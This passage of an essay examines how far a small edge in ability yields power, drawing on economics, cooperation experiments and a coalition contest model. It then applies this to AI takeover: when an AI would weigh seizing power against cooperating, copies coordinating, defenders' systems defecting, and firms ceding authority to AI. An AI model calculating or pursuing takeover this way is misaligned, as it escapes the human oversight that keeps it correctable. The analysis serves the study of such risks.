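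The point about mistakes comes from Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose 100 workers each carry out one step in making a product, and any mistake makes it worthless. If every worker gets their step right 99 per cent of the time, 37 per cent of the products work. Replacing one worker with someone who gets it right 98 per cent of the time reduces output by only 1 per cent. Replacing all 100 cuts the share of working products to 13 per cent, a fall of nearly two thirds. A small difference in skill therefore matters much more when all the workers share it than when only one has it. Econlib describes a model in which Jones adds a "foolproof" sector for less skilled workers, which helps explain how pay can differ little within a country but greatly between countries.

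This evidence doesn't prove that high scores make countries rich, because rich countries can afford better schools, food and health care, which may raise scores. Jones cites a study of two groups of Indian villages with similar schooling and living standards, where excessive fluoride in the drinking water was associated with a difference of 13 IQ points. But he argues that growth can't have produced East Asia's high scores, because they were already above 100 before its economies became rich.

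That reply relies on poor data. Jones's national averages come from estimates that the psychologist Richard Lynn compiled with co-authors. According to a critique published by LSE (2023), Lynn never gave a method for choosing which studies to include, and the African samples he chose had lower scores than those he left out. Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database* reports that some countries' samples contained too many children or rural people. Journals have retracted two papers that used the data, including one on infectious disease that Jones cites. Even Warne (2022), replying to critics of the estimates, accepts that the estimates alone can't explain why countries' scores differ.

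International school tests in mathematics and science are a better source. *For long-term economic development, only skills matter*, by Eric Hanushek in IZA World of Labor, compares 50 countries between 1960 and 2000. Countries that scored 1 standard deviation higher grew about 2 percentage points a year faster, enough to make a country roughly 2.2 times as rich after 40 years as it would otherwise have been. Hanushek also compared scores up to 1984 with growth from 1985 to 2009, which can't have caused the earlier scores. The relation was almost twice as strong.

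Komatsu and Rappleye (2017) made a similar comparison and reached a different conclusion. Test scores had originally explained 57 per cent of the variation in countries' growth, but scores from 1964 to 2003 explained only 11 per cent of the variation between 1995 and 2014. This is compatible in principle with Hanushek's figure, which measures how much faster high-scoring countries grew rather than how closely individual countries followed the pattern. Still, such a weak relation is a poor guide to which country will grow faster.

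Productivity may also rise faster at higher levels of national cognitive ability, as *Nonlinear Effects of Cognitive Ability on Economic Productivity* reports. As with Swedish wages, a constant percentage gain for each added point of ability would be enough to produce this pattern when productivity is measured in money.

National income translates into power more directly than a salary does, because a government can tax it to pay for an army. Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, while Britain, which had many people like him, built a global empire. Britain's advantage may have come from accumulated knowledge and organisation rather than from the British being cleverer than the people they ruled. Barak and Edelman point out that the scientific revolution transformed the world economy without any improvement in human brains,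 and that Newton's crucial advantage over Archimedes was living later.

### Cooperation in repeated games

Jones's claim about cooperation is easier to test, because researchers can decide who plays with whom. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to defect, or betray the other, in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. Two players who cooperated got 48 points each, and two who defected got 25 each. If only one defected, that player got 50 and the other 12. After every round there was a 75 per cent chance of another with the same partner, so a player who defected to gain 2 points risked losing far more later.

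The students first took a reasoning test. Proto and colleagues then put higher scorers in some sessions and lower scorers in others, without telling them why. Both groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but the rate then rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the higher-scoring group and stayed at about 40 per cent in the other. Much of the difference arose because lower-scoring players more often defected straight after a round in which both players had cooperated. In a game without this temptation to defect, the two groups cooperated equally well.

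Kindness alone doesn't explain the higher scorers' cooperation, because when the chance of another round was only 50 per cent, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session. Suppose a player thinks the partner will either cooperate until betrayed or always defect. With a 75 per cent chance of another round, starting by cooperating is the better choice if the partner is at least 16 per cent likely to be the cooperative type. With a 50 per cent chance of another round, the threshold rises to 38 per cent.

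These groups were far apart in ability, with the upper half averaging about 1.6 SD above the lower half if scores follow a normal curve. A smaller edge seems to bring a smaller gain. Jones reports an earlier comparison of dozens of experiments at American universities, which found 5 to 8 per cent more cooperation where a university's average SAT score was 100 points higher.

Mixed sessions are more relevant to power, because abler players could exploit the others. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022), in *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, found no pattern of exploitation among 214 people. Lower scorers did better in mixed groups than among themselves, and higher scorers did worse. In roughly the first half of each session, players in high-scoring groups earned about 2.5 points a round more than players in mixed groups, while those in low-scoring groups earned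 about 5.6 points less. Higher scorers in mixed groups also became less willing to resume cooperation after a partner had defected.

Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that telling players about one another's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because higher scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less. The games give a clever player little scope for exploitation, though, because nobody can make threats, recruit allies or prevent the other player from defecting.

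### One strong party against five rivals

Cooperation matters most when several weaker parties face a stronger one. Suppose that one party has a strength of 1.2, each of its five rivals has a strength of 1, and the chance of winning is proportional to strength. Against a single rival, the strong party wins with a probability of

1.2 / (1.2 + 1) = 55 per cent.

If all five rivals unite and their strengths add up, this falls to

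1.2 / (1.2 + 5) = 19 per cent.

A higher decisiveness parameter makes differences in strength matter more, so the strong party does better against one rival and worse against five together. The last column of the table shows what happens if the strong party fights the rivals one at a time and adds the strength of each rival it defeats to its own.

| Decisiveness | Beats one rival | Beats five united rivals | Beats all five in turn |
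|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | 59% | 5% | 41% |
| 5 | 71% | 0.08% | 70% |
| 10 | 86% | One in 1.6 million | 86% |

Whether the rivals unite or lose their strength one by one makes no difference at a decisiveness of 1, but at 5 it largely determines the outcome. If they lose it one by one, only the strong party's first fight is in serious doubt, because after winning it the strong party has a strength of 2.2, while each remaining rival still has 1.

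If all five rivals unite, they could lose three quarters of their combined strength to quarrels and still be slightly stronger than the leader. If only two unite, the leader has a 38 per cent chance of beating them at a decisiveness of 1 and a 7 per cent chance at a decisiveness of 5.

The leader can look for allies too. If two of the five join it, their combined strength is 3.2 against 3 for the other three. One of the weaker parties would need three allies to be ahead of everyone else combined, so in this example a 20 per cent lead is worth one ally. A slightly weaker party that is better at winning trust could easily make up that difference.

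The coalition's odds also affect whether an AI would try to seize power. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that classic accounts of the risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over the world very easily and in many ways. When takeover is harder than that, an AI has to weigh what it might lose by trying. If failure would leave it with nothing, an AI with a 19 per cent chance of success does better to cooperate whenever cooperation is worth more than 19 per cent as much as a successful takeover.

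### People equipped with other AI systems

People resisting an AI would probably have AI systems of their own, as the human chief executive does in Barak and Edelman's imagined contest between two firms. Outthinking unaided humans would therefore not be enough for an AI with long-term goals to take control. Systems with long-term goals would have to be so much more useful in several key fields that anyone relying on systems with short-term goals would be at a severe disadvantage.

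Barak and Edelman doubt that this will happen, partly because people can often check an answer that they couldn't have found themselves. Researchers may also be able to extract useful parts of a system with long-term goals and use them without those goals. For defence, they suggest, for example, that people with AI coding tools could produce much more software that is mathematically proven to be secure, which would also help against human hackers.

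Barak and Edelman note that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. There seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the person no longer added anything. If people became equally unnecessary in cyber-defence or military planning, having them check every decision would only slow their side down.

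The result would then depend on the defenders' AI systems, and on whether those systems stayed loyal. If most people used copies of the same few models, a defender's system might have the same aims as the attacker's. In the example above, the coalition could lose members without the leader having to persuade anyone.

A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objects that an AI needs only one long-term plan that works, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to show that none exists. That is true, but the AI would have to recognise the right plan beforehand. If it can't predict events much better than people can, it may choose one of the many plans that fail.

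### Copies, coordination and delegated authority

Patel's examples all concern people, who can't copy themselves. One reader replies that a single AI is already a collective, because it can make copies, pass memories to them and communicate with them more easily than with people. A commenter on Patel's Effective Altruism Forum crosspost imagines thousands of nearly identical copies that combine a great physicist's understanding with a successful politician's feel for people.

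This is a serious reply, but the commenter assumes an AI about 1,000 times as capable as humanity, which is a huge edge. Copying alone doesn't turn a small edge into a large one if rivals can copy their systems too. Suppose two companies each run 10,000 copies, and one company's model is 20 per cent better. If the copies' work simply adds up, the ratio of strengths is still 1.2 to 1. To be as likely to beat five united rivals as it is to beat one, the leader would need five times as many copies as each of them, which would be a very large advantage in computing power. Against people who had no comparable AI, thousands of capable copies would be a large advantage from the start.

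Identical copies may also make the same mistakes. In Perri's example, two ordinary workers together can outdo a star, but only because their failures are independent. If two copies always fail on the same jobs, the second adds nothing to the chance of success.

In coordination, by contrast, a small edge in reliability can add up to a large one. If five allies each have a 95 per cent chance of staying loyal in any given year, the chance that all five are still loyal after ten years is 8 per cent. If each has a 99 per cent chance, it is 61 per cent. AI systems that shared the same aims could gain a lot from being slightly more dependable than human allies. But copies of the same model don't automatically work together. In the bargaining experiments described earlier, they readily negotiated against each other when their instructions put them on opposite sides. Rivals could also use AI systems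 to hold their own coalition together.

Being slightly more persuasive can win a candidate a close election, but it won't close a 20-point gap. Persuading an army to abandon its government would usually take a much larger advantage, unless the officers were already close to switching sides.

An AI needs less of an edge to be given authority voluntarily than to gain power in any other way. Suppose 1,000 companies want an AI to manage their purchasing, and one model is 1 per cent better than the next best at the same price. All 1,000 might choose it. This is Rosen's superstar effect, except that these customers also let the model make decisions for them. Patel expects automated firms to "outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways", which could happen even if no single AI outthinks everyone.

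Barak and Edelman doubt that sensible boards would blindly follow an AI that couldn't explain its strategy. But if unexplained decisions turned out to be more profitable, a company that insisted on understanding every decision could lose business to one that didn't.

As long as companies can easily take the authority back, the model's position resembles that of a chief executive whom the board can dismiss. Taking it back becomes harder once a company has let its purchasing staff go and nobody left knows how to do their work. The company can then replace the AI only if another system is ready to take over.
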